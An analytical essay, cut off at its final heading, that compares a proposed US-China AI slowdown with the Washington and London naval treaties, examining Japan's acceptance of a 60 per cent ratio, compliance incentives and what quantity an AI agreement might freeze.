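# Would an AI slowdown hold if it locked in the leader's advantage? The evidence of the Washington and London naval treaties

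## The naval treaties and the AI slowdown now proposed

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battle fleets of the five strongest naval powers. The United States and Britain took equal shares, Japan accepted about 60 per cent of either's share, and France and Italy each accepted about a third. The treaty system ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. It is the closest precedent for an AI slowdown that would lock in the leader's advantage.

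In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems). Proponents also call this pacing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) addresses the obvious American objection that slowing down could hand the lead to China. An agreement that bound both countries would partly answer this objection. But it could also freeze the American lead, and China would have to sign as the laggard, the party that is behind at signing, while the United States signed as the leader. Japan was the laggard in 1922, behind two leaders, and it accepted a fixed ratio, a limit that sets each party's permitted strength as a constant proportion of another's.

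### Limiting fleets by weight

Capital ships were battleships, which carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour, and battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but usually gave up some armour for speed. Admirals of the 1920s expected these ships to decide a war at sea, and finance ministers dreaded their cost. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924), the official British print, counted any new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches.

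The treaties measured fleets by weight because it comes closer to fighting power than the number of ships does. A count of hulls would have treated the Italian *Roma*, at about 12,400 tons, as equal to the British *Hood*, at 41,200. Guns, armour and engines are all heavy, so a designer who wants more of one must take less of another or build a bigger ship. Outsiders can also estimate weight. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so a naval architect who knows its length, beam and draught can work out roughly what it weighs. The parties agreed to send one another these dimensions for each replacement ship, at the start of building and again on completion.

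The remaining difficulty was fuel. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships mostly stayed in the Mediterranean, so a limit on fully loaded weight would have put the United States at a disadvantage because its ships had to carry more fuel. The negotiators settled on standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, calls this a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in that condition. It reduced the American disadvantage but did not remove it, since a hull with room for more fuel is itself heavier.

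The five powers agreed to the following tonnages. A treaty ton is 2,240 pounds, and the last column converts the French and Italian figures from metric tons.

| Power | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Share of American ceiling | Aircraft-carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 18 ships, 500,650 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 22 ships, 580,450 tons |
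| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 10 ships, about 217,700 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 10 ships, about 179,900 tons |

The capital-ship tonnage ceilings are easier to understand as numbers of ships. At 35,000 tons each, the limit for a new capital ship, they equal fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Dividing the American, British and Japanese numbers by three gives the familiar 5:5:3 ratio.

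These ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, the weight a fleet could reach once new ships had replaced old ones. The fleets of 1922 did not match them, as Japan at first kept 60 per cent of the American tonnage but only 52 per cent of the British. On the original schedule, the three navies would have finished replacing their ships in 1942. In the meantime they agreed to begin almost no capital ships for ten years from November 1921. They also gave up ships already under construction. The scrapping tables list thirteen unfinished American ships, six unfinished Japanese ships and eight more that Japan had planned but not begun, though each navy could convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers.

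The Washington treaty set no totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. At Geneva in 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on totals for these smaller ships, mainly because the Americans and British could not agree on cruisers. The three countries reached an agreement at London in April 1930. The London treaty also prolonged the pause in battleship building. In its first article, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties gave up their rights to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. The United States and Britain went down to fifteen capital ships each, and Japan to nine, years ahead of schedule.

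Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. A second London conference opened a year later, and the Japanese delegation left it in January 1936. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but set no ratio between fleets. The Washington and London tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

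### Compute, and how far apart the two powers are

The usual candidate for an AI equivalent of tonnage is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numerical settings in the model, called weights, until it performs well. Developers then run the trained model for users. Analysts measure compute either by counting chips, which are a stock, like a fleet in harbour, or by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips have performed.

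Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought on 29 October 2026, put the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The American lead in research and development is far smaller, at a few months. The compute figure is a round ratio of national totals, and Parrack presents the argument based on it as preliminary analysis, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Those two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

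The national ratio of compute matters more once a model exists, because it then affects how many copies each country can run. Parrack supposes that China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for running models and the United States has eight and a half, or seventeen times as much. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research and still keep its real advantage. He also considers how that advantage might fail. China could pool its compute in one national effort while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls on chips could break down.

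Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips and related technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He also confirmed that the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. Bessent was defending the administration's chip restrictions at the time, so his estimate is hardly neutral, but it is similar to Parrack's.

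An agreement that froze each country's compute at present levels would leave China with about 11 per cent of the American total, whereas Japan's naval ceiling was 60 per cent of the American one. If the agreement instead froze the quality of the best models, China would be a few months behind. How unequal a slowdown looks to China therefore depends heavily on what it freezes. In Parrack's account, the United States can accept pacing because its compute advantage would outlast the slowdown, but China would have to agree to that same advantage.

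### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

At the Washington meeting in late September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply a narrower subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments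 confirmed the channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

American officials were quick to stress the limits of the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was warmer. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he described an agreement to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

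Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) set the speech beside a September remark that illustrates the leader's side of the lock-in problem, in which Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

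Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records a decision to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to address its security risks together. One report, BigGo Finance's *US, China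 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither government is known to have published a text of them.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development, including how large a model either country may train or how many chips it may own. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans in charge of major military operations, which is a rule about the use of AI rather than its development. The restrictions on Chinese compute are American export controls, to which China never consented. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the tightened controls cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing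 power.

### The question, and two reasons for care

A slowdown that locked in the leader's advantage would hold only if China signed it and then stayed in after its own industry had grown and it had begun to resent the terms. Japan signed the Washington treaty and remained bound by it for more than thirteen years after it came into force.

The naval system is essentially one case, however. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 had the same principal parties and the same ratio at their core, and there is no way to test whether Japan would have left without the Great Depression or its seizure of Manchuria. France and Italy offer a partial comparison, since they accepted lower ratios than Japan did. France objected from the start. When it deposited its ratification in August 1923, its representative declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests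 and could not extend to other classes of ship. But both countries belonged to the same system and lived through the same decade, so they add less evidence than two independent cases would.

The other reason is that ships differ from software. Under the 1922 rules a capital ship normally served for twenty years before its owner could replace it, and work on the successor could begin three years before that date, which gave rivals time to notice. A developer can train a model in months, and anyone who steals the weights has the whole model; Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft or imitation. Better methods also get more from the same chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, and a limit on chips restricts only the physical compute. The negotiators at Washington foresaw technical change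 and provided for a conference to consider it eight years after the treaty came into force. An interval that long would cover nearly the whole history of OpenAI's GPT models, the first of which was released eight years and five months before the Shenzhen meeting.

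## Why Japan accepted sixty per cent

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, half of them new. He then named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to give up in return. The full plan appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the printed record of the opening speeches. All three navies would abandon their building programmes and scrap some of their older ships. Each navy's share of capital-ship tonnage would be based on its existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships.

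| Power | New ships given up | Tons when complete | Older ships scrapped | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| British Empire | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

The Associated Press reported a total of 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons in The Tampa Times. The tonnage includes the four new British battlecruisers, but the ship count does not. The plan gave no tonnage for the eight further ships that Japan had not yet begun.

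The offer was expensive for the United States, which had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen new ships, some of them over 80 per cent complete. Each navy would keep as many capital ships as the final treaty at first allowed, but the ceilings for later replacements were slightly lower than the treaty's, at 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan (The Spectator, 1921).

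Hughes's figures also suggest what Japan could expect if the conference failed. Japan's seven new ships came to 47 per cent of the new American tonnage, so if both countries had finished the ships they had begun, Japan would have had a lower ratio in the newest ships than the 60 per cent Hughes was offering it overall. It could have done better only if it had built the other eight ships as well and Congress had ordered nothing more. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, describes Japan's "eight-eight" plan as a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. To keep to that age limit, Japan would have had to finish two such ships a year indefinitely.

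Japan could not easily afford its naval expansion. Its naval spending had risen from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921 (Fanning, 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*), and the navy took the largest share of the national budget. An American naval commentary suggested that limitation might save Japan from ruin, or from starting a war early to justify what it had spent (*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, reprinted by Teaching American History). Hara Kei, who was prime minister until he was assassinated eight days before the conference opened, had also hoped that a naval agreement would bring the admirals closer to his cabinet and weaken the army's hold on foreign policy.

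The U.S. Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised on the design and building of the fleet, thought 60 per cent too generous and wanted to hold Japan to about half of American strength. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that President Harding's instructions were to talk sweetly to the other powers at first and then, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" But Harding could not be sure that Congress would fund a race, and Fanning judges that Hughes knew the American public would not approve large spending on arms. The Japanese government, however, could hardly count on Congress refusing.

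### Why ten percentage points mattered

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous military history site, dates this planning ratio to 1907, years before the conference. In those years a small group of instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo was working out the navy's doctrine. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* names Akiyama, Sato Tetsutaro and Suzuki Kantaro as the three leading instructors. The navy came to plan for a war in which the American fleet would have to cross the Pacific. Japanese forces would wear it down on the way, and the Japanese battle fleet would then fight the remaining ships near Japan.

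American officers made much the same calculation. They assumed a fleet lost about 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its main base, because weed and barnacles slowed the hulls, machinery went without proper repair, crews tired, and the enemy attacked along the route. By this rule, an American fleet would reach the western Pacific with 70 per cent of its strength. If the Americans started with ten units and the Japanese with seven, the two fleets would be equally strong when they fought.

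Small differences between fleets grow in a gunnery battle, so the gap between a Japanese fleet of six and one of seven mattered more than it might seem. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this effect during the First World War in what is now known as his square law. *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, by MacKay, Price and Wood, uses the law to re-examine the battle of Jutland, the main fleet action of that war.

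The law assumes identical ships, each able to fire at any enemy ship. In any short interval, the American and Japanese fleets each lose ships in proportion to the number of enemy ships still firing. Each fleet's losses multiplied by its own size give the same result, because both equal the product of the two fleet sizes and the same rate of fire. The squares of the two fleet sizes therefore shrink by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle. When the smaller fleet is gone, the number of ships left in the larger one is the square root of that difference.

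If seven units meet seven, the difference between the squares is zero and neither side wins. If seven American units meet six Japanese, the difference is 49 minus 36, or 13, and the square root of 13 is about 3.6. The Americans would destroy the whole Japanese fleet and have about half of their own left. NavWeaps works through a gunnery duel minute by minute, with a similar result. The stronger fleet sinks its first two opponents at intervals of 14 minutes and loses its own first ship after 35 minutes. It then has three ships against two and wins without losing another.

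The 10 per cent rule was only a planning assumption, and in real battles smoke, darkness and torpedoes could all stop a fleet from concentrating its fire. But officers on both sides believed that the difference between 60 and 70 per cent could decide a war, and their belief was what mattered in the negotiation. The Japanese navy thought it had a fair chance of winning in its own waters at 70 per cent, and the American navy thought it could still relieve the Philippines, then an American possession, if Japan was held to 60. No ratio could satisfy both navies, so Hughes and the Japanese had to find something else to trade.

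### Telegrams, a battleship and the Pacific bases

Hughes knew more about the Japanese position than the Japanese delegates realised. Herbert Yardley ran the Cipher Bureau, a secret codebreaking office in New York, for the State and War Departments. According to the U.S. Army, his team broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. Yardley later published a telegram of 28 November 1921 in which the Japanese government told its delegates to try for 65 per cent if they could not get 70. They could accept 60 only as a last resort, and were then to seek a guarantee that Pacific defences would at least stay as they were.

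Historians disagree about how much the decrypts helped. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the intelligence mixed, since Yardley's office finished some translations after the press had reported the same facts, but still credits the decrypts with helping the American negotiators push Japan to the lowest ratio it would accept. John Ferris is more doubtful in his commentary in Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*. The New York Times had guessed Japan's breaking point without any decrypts, and Ferris thinks the strong American bargaining position might have produced 5:5:3 anyway. On either view, the telegrams may have made Hughes more confident about holding out.

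The delegations argued separately over the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping as launched but unfinished. The Japanese replied that it was complete and refused to give it up. Under the final lists in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*, an older ship. In compensation, the United States could finish two more modern battleships while scrapping two old ones, and Britain could build two new ships while scrapping four. The tonnage ceilings for all three navies rose by 5 per cent to their treaty levels, so the ratio stayed the same.

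The Japanese delegation saved a ship that mattered to the navy at home, but Japan gained little military advantage from it. Under Hughes's first plan, Japan and the United States would each have had one battleship with 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. Instead, Japan ended up with two and the United States with three. Japan's capital-ship tonnage fell from 60 per cent of the American total when the treaty was signed to about 57 per cent once the Americans had finished their extra ships.

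The freeze on bases mattered far more. In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their fortifications and naval bases as they were across much of the Pacific. They could repair and replace worn-out equipment, but not build new bases, enlarge repair facilities or strengthen coastal defences. For the United States this covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. Britain had to leave Hong Kong as it was but could develop Singapore, which lies west of the restricted zone's boundary at 110 degrees east. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and other outlying islands, but its home islands were exempt.

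The 30 per cent loss in crossing the Pacific depended on the Americans having no major base nearby. If they had built one at Guam or Manila, their ships could have docked and refitted there before the battle. The table applies Lanchester's law to an American fleet of ten units after different losses of strength on the way. The 10 per cent row illustrates what a good forward base might have achieved.

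| Strength lost in crossing | American units on arrival | Against 7 Japanese units | Against 6 Japanese units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.7 American units survive | 6.7 American units survive |
| 30% | 7 | Even | 3.6 American units survive |
| 40% | 6 | 3.6 Japanese units survive | Even |

On these assumptions, Japan was better off with 60 per cent and no American forward base than with 70 per cent and a good one. In the first case 3.6 American units survive, and in the second 5.7. A freeze on bases could therefore make up for ten percentage points of tonnage. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes Japan as accepting a lower limit in return for the pledge on bases, and Fanning writes that the delegates hoped the freeze would induce Japan to accept the ratio.

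Japan gained more from the freeze on bases than the United States gave up. The freeze infuriated American naval officers. Captain Dudley Knox argued in articles and a book that the country could no longer defend the Philippines, and Fanning agrees that the freeze made defending them nearly impossible. But Fanning adds that Hughes and Harding probably realised that Americans would never have paid for that defence. If so, the United States gave up bases that Congress was unlikely to fund, while Japan removed a threat that its planners had to take seriously.

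At Washington, Japan also gave up the alliance with Britain that had been in force since 1902. A four-power treaty replaced it, but committed the signatories only to confer in a dispute. The alliance had weakened by then, but without it Japan would have faced an arms race alone.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation, which made it easier for the navy to accept the result. His followers later defended 60 per cent on industrial grounds. They argued that American factories and shipyards were so large that even a 70 per cent ratio would not win Japan a war in the Pacific, and that an open race could leave Japan much further behind than a treaty would. They saw the fleet as a deterrent to an American attack. Their opponents expected to fight the American navy and could not accept a ratio at which they would probably lose.

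### The London bargain of 1930

Britain and the United States entered the London conference in January 1930 intending to extend the 60 per cent ratio to smaller warships. The Japanese delegates asked for 70 per cent in these ships overall and in heavy cruisers in particular, which carried 8-inch guns. Japanese admirals regarded the heavy cruiser as nearly a capital ship and hoped it would make up for their weakness in battleships. They also wanted 78,000 tons of submarines, whatever the other navies had.

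The treaty set these limits for the end of 1936. The tonnages come from the text in NavWeaps, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
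| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan thus came within a quarter of a percentage point of its overall demand, but it did less well in the classes its strategy relied on most. The treaty gave it parity in submarines, but only about two thirds of the tonnage it had wanted. Japan needed submarines to attack an American fleet crossing the Pacific, so the number of its own boats mattered more than parity.

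The dispute over heavy cruisers nearly broke up the conference. Japan already had its twelve ships built or under way, while the United States still had to build most of its eighteen. As Fanning puts it, the Americans were in effect asking Japan to stop while they caught up. David Reed, an American senator, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, worked out a compromise in February and March. The United States kept its right to eighteen heavy cruisers but agreed to delay the last three. It could not begin the sixteenth before 1933 or finish it before 1936, and the seventeenth and eighteenth would follow at one-year intervals.

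In practice, the treaty gave Japan a much better ratio than the nominal 60 per cent. Until the end of 1935 the Americans could have at most fifteen heavy cruisers, totalling 150,000 tons, and Japan's 108,400 tons would be 72 per cent of that. If the Americans completed a sixteenth in 1936, the ratio would fall to about 68 per cent. It would reach 60 per cent only with the eighteenth ship in 1938, more than a year after the treaty expired. The Americans could therefore tell the Senate that they had kept the 60 per cent ratio, while the Japanese cabinet could tell its navy that it had 70 per cent for as long as the treaty lasted. The Americans had also given up some of their plans, since they had arrived with a programme of twenty-three heavy cruisers, as A. V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament, according to British Official Wireless' *The Naval Treaty*.

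Historians disagree about who thought of the delay. Fanning says the Japanese diplomat Saito Hiroshi suggested it to the British negotiator Robert Craigie. Ferris says Craigie thought of it and secretly passed it to the Japanese as a fallback position. Craigie was well placed to know what they would accept, because British codebreakers read almost all of the Japanese delegation's traffic during the conference, including messages that its civilian and naval members were hiding from each other.

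On 14 March the delegation sent the foreign minister a message recommending the compromise. The delegates reported that the Americans had practically recognised the 70 per cent principle and did not want to look as if they had surrendered. They expected no further concessions and warned of the consequences if the conference failed because of Japan. The cabinet accepted on 1 April, over the naval staff's objections. Vice Admiral Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the vice minister, argued that Japan could improve its individual ships, expand its naval aviation and ask for a higher ratio in 1936. The treaty allowed for such a request, since it provided for a new conference in 1935 and stated that its terms would not prejudice any party's position there.

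Some American admirals conceded part of the Japanese case. Fanning reports that William Pratt and several others later testified that a 10:7 ratio would let their fleet protect Hawaii without having to operate in Japanese waters. The two navies' demands conflicted mainly because each wanted to be able to win in the western Pacific. If the United States had aimed only to defend Hawaii, and Japan only its home waters, 70 per cent might have suited both.

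### When the weaker party has reason to comply

Both bargains gave Japan reasons to sign, but after signing, a government still has to decide each year whether to comply. In a simple game-theory model of that decision, the laggard gets a benefit *a* in each period under the treaty, counting money saved, security and national standing. In an open race it would get *p*. If it cheats, it gets an extra gain *g* per period until the other side finds out, which takes *d* periods. After that the treaty collapses and both sides race.

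A party that complies receives *a* in every period. One that cheats receives *a* + *g* in each of the first *d* periods and *p* in every period after that. Compared with complying, a cheater therefore gains *g* per period at first, then loses *a* − *p* in every later period.

To compare the two, the laggard has to decide how much the future counts. The discount factor *D* expresses this: if *D* is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now. Over an endless series of periods, the first *d* periods then carry a share 1 − *D*^*d* of the total weight, and all later periods carry the remaining *D*^*d*. The laggard complies if the later loss, multiplied by its weight, is at least as large as the early gain multiplied by its own:

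(*a* − *p*) × *D*^*d* ≥ *g* × (1 − *D*^*d*)

Dividing both sides by *D*^*d* gives the condition in its usual form:

*a* − *p* ≥ *g*(1 − *D*^*d*) / *D*^*d*

The left side is the margin by which the treaty beats a race, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a gain from cheating of 2, the treaty has to be better than a race by about 0.22 per period if the other side detects cheating after one period. The margin has to be about 1.05 if detection takes four periods, and about 2.65 if it takes eight. A less patient government needs a larger margin. With a discount factor of 0.8 and detection after four periods, it rises to 2.9. The required margin also rises when a treaty is about to expire, because a government that cheats has less future benefit to lose.

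In this model, a treaty can become unstable even if the fleets don't change. Suppose that at signing *a* is 3 and *p* is 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 and the laggard complies even if detection takes four periods. Ten years later, the laggard's public sees the ratio as an insult, which lowers *a* to 2.7, and its admirals have become confident that they could do well in a race, which raises *p* to 1.9. The margin is now 0.8, which is still enough for the laggard to comply if the other side would detect cheating after one period, but not if detection would take four.

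The two Japanese factions of 1930 disagreed in particular about *p*. Admiral Kato's followers expected that a building race would leave Japan with far less than 60 per cent. Kato Kanji (no relation), the chief of the naval staff, believed that Japan could build up to 70 per cent if the conference broke down. Suzuki Kantaro had helped to write the doctrine in which the navy first planned for 70 per cent, but he now sided with the moderates and said that "only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing" (quoted in Peter Mauch's commentary in Webster).

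The model covers secret cheating. A government that leaves openly, with proper notice, makes no hidden gain, so *g* is zero and the condition becomes that *a* must be at least as large as *p*. A laggard can therefore gain from cheating secretly even if it prefers the treaty to an open race. When it gives notice, as Japan did in 1934, its leaders have presumably concluded that the race is better. The model simplifies how governments behave. They disagree internally about what the treaty is worth, and the other side may answer a small violation with a protest instead of an arms race.

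A leader that knows the worst terms a laggard will accept can push for exactly those terms, as Hughes did with the decrypted telegrams. But a laggard that has signed at its minimum needs only a little resentment or confidence to want to leave, so Hughes's tactic looks less clever. The Reed-Matsudaira compromise instead let Japan have, for several years, a better ratio than the Americans would formally admit.

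The leader complies under a matching condition, that *A* − *P* is at least *G*(1 − *D*^*e*) / *D*^*e*, where *A* is its benefit under the treaty, *P* is its benefit in a race, *G* is its gain from cheating and *e* is the number of periods before the laggard finds out. The leader usually expects to win a race, so its *P* is high, which tends to make this condition harder to meet than the laggard's. In the 1920s, however, Congress did not want to pay for a race, and a leader whose voters will not pay for one has little to gain from breaking the treaty. Ferris notes that American reluctance to fund the navy had brought the real ratio of British, American and Japanese strength to almost 5:4.5:3.

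Both conditions have to hold at once. A higher ratio for Japan would have raised *a* and lowered *A*, so neither side could gain much through the ratio alone. A bargain was possible because ending the race saved everyone money and the freeze on bases helped Japan more than it hurt the United States.

### When relative power is changing

So far the payoffs have changed only because feelings and expectations did. The problem is harder when the balance of power is shifting and both sides can see it. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's settlement once it can demand a better one. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while it still has the advantage.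 Fearon called this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the danger is greatest when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the two sides gain from peace in any one period. The rising side then cannot offer enough today to make up for what its rival will lose later.

The same reasoning applies to an arms race as to a war. A fixed ratio is a promise to keep relative strength constant, and the side that expects to grow faster has a reason to abandon it later. In 1921 that side was the United States, if Kato Tomosaburo's followers were right about American industry. Japan needed some assurance that the Americans would not sign, wait and then outbuild it. Hughes provided much of this assurance by scrapping a dozen or so unfinished American ships, which would take years to replace. A fortified base at Guam would also have taken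 years to build, so Japan did not have to trust American intentions very far.

The London treaty had its own commitment problem. Japan's ratio in heavy cruisers would start at 72 per cent and fall on a known schedule to 68, 64 and finally 60, if the Americans built all three delayed ships. A party in that position does better to renegotiate or leave before the decline than after it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, while it still held its best ratio. The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the conference planned for 1935 would have forced a decision at about that time anyway.

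The United States and China could reasonably disagree about which of them is rising in AI. If Chinese companies learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, China will expect to do better in a race in 2030 than it would today, and a ratio fixed now will look worse to it every year. If Parrack is right that the American advantage in compute will outlast a slowdown, China has to worry about what the United States will do afterwards. The battleships that Hughes gave up in 1921 were scrapped, but an American promise to pause training would leave the chips in their data centres, where developers could use them again as soon as the pause ended.

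## What an AI agreement would hold fixed

The naval negotiators counted tons, but governments that wanted to slow AI would have to choose their own quantity, and nobody has yet settled on one. Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that companies and officials like the idea of pacing, but "no one knows what that means". Two months earlier, Leicht and Singer (2026) asked in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* whether a standard should refer to what models can do, how companies allocate compute, or how they divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

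Most proposals for an AI agreement would limit one of four quantities: the stock of chips, the compute that developers spend on research, the size of a single training run, or the speed of progress. China would be locked into second place under some of these limits and would catch up under others.

### Chips and research compute

The table uses Parrack's estimate of nine to one as a convenient starting point, with nine units of chips in the United States and one in China. It shows where four rules would leave the two countries after two years.

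| Rule for the two chip stocks | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither may grow | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| Both double once | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 | 16 |
| Each adds 4 units a year | 17 | 9 | 1.9 to 1 | 8 |
| Only China grows, doubling every year | 9 | 4 | 2.25 to 1 | 5 |

A freeze on AI chips preserves both the ratio between the two sides' stocks and the gap between them. If both stocks double, the ratio holds but the gap doubles. The naval powers did not face this problem because their ceilings did not grow. The difference between the American and Japanese ceilings stayed at 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest permitted size. AI companies keep adding chips, so an agreement that fixed only the ratio would let the American surplus grow every year.

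Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on what the chips are for. If the two countries used AI to attack each other's computer networks and defend their own, the ratio would probably matter more. For uses in its hospitals and factories, China would care mainly about its own total, so it would gain from a doubling. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that countries can lead in different things at once. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and schools.

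An equal yearly allowance would leave China far better off. In the table's third row, its stock rises from 11 to 53 per cent of the American stock in two years, although the absolute gap does not shrink. But to use its full allowance, China would have to make or buy four times its present stock every year, and American export controls are meant to stop it from buying the best chips.

Governments could instead leave the stock of compute alone and limit how much of it goes into research. The limit could be a share of each country's compute or a fixed amount, and the two would have very different effects. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule based on shares. American companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for serving outside customers and perhaps 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave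 5 per cent for making models more capable. If both countries adopted these shares, the United States would have 0.45 units for such research and China 0.05. Both would slow down, but the ratio would still be nine to one.

If each country had a fixed half unit and their researchers were equally good, the two would do research at about the same speed. China's lag would stop growing, but the United States would keep its seventeenfold advantage in running models.

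Parrack also considers setting American research compute at twice the Chinese level. Research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so American research would go about 1.4 times as fast as China's. In a year the United States would make as much progress as China would in 17 months, and its lead would grow by five months. The square-root relation is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing individual companies, not whole countries.

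### Training runs and the speed of progress

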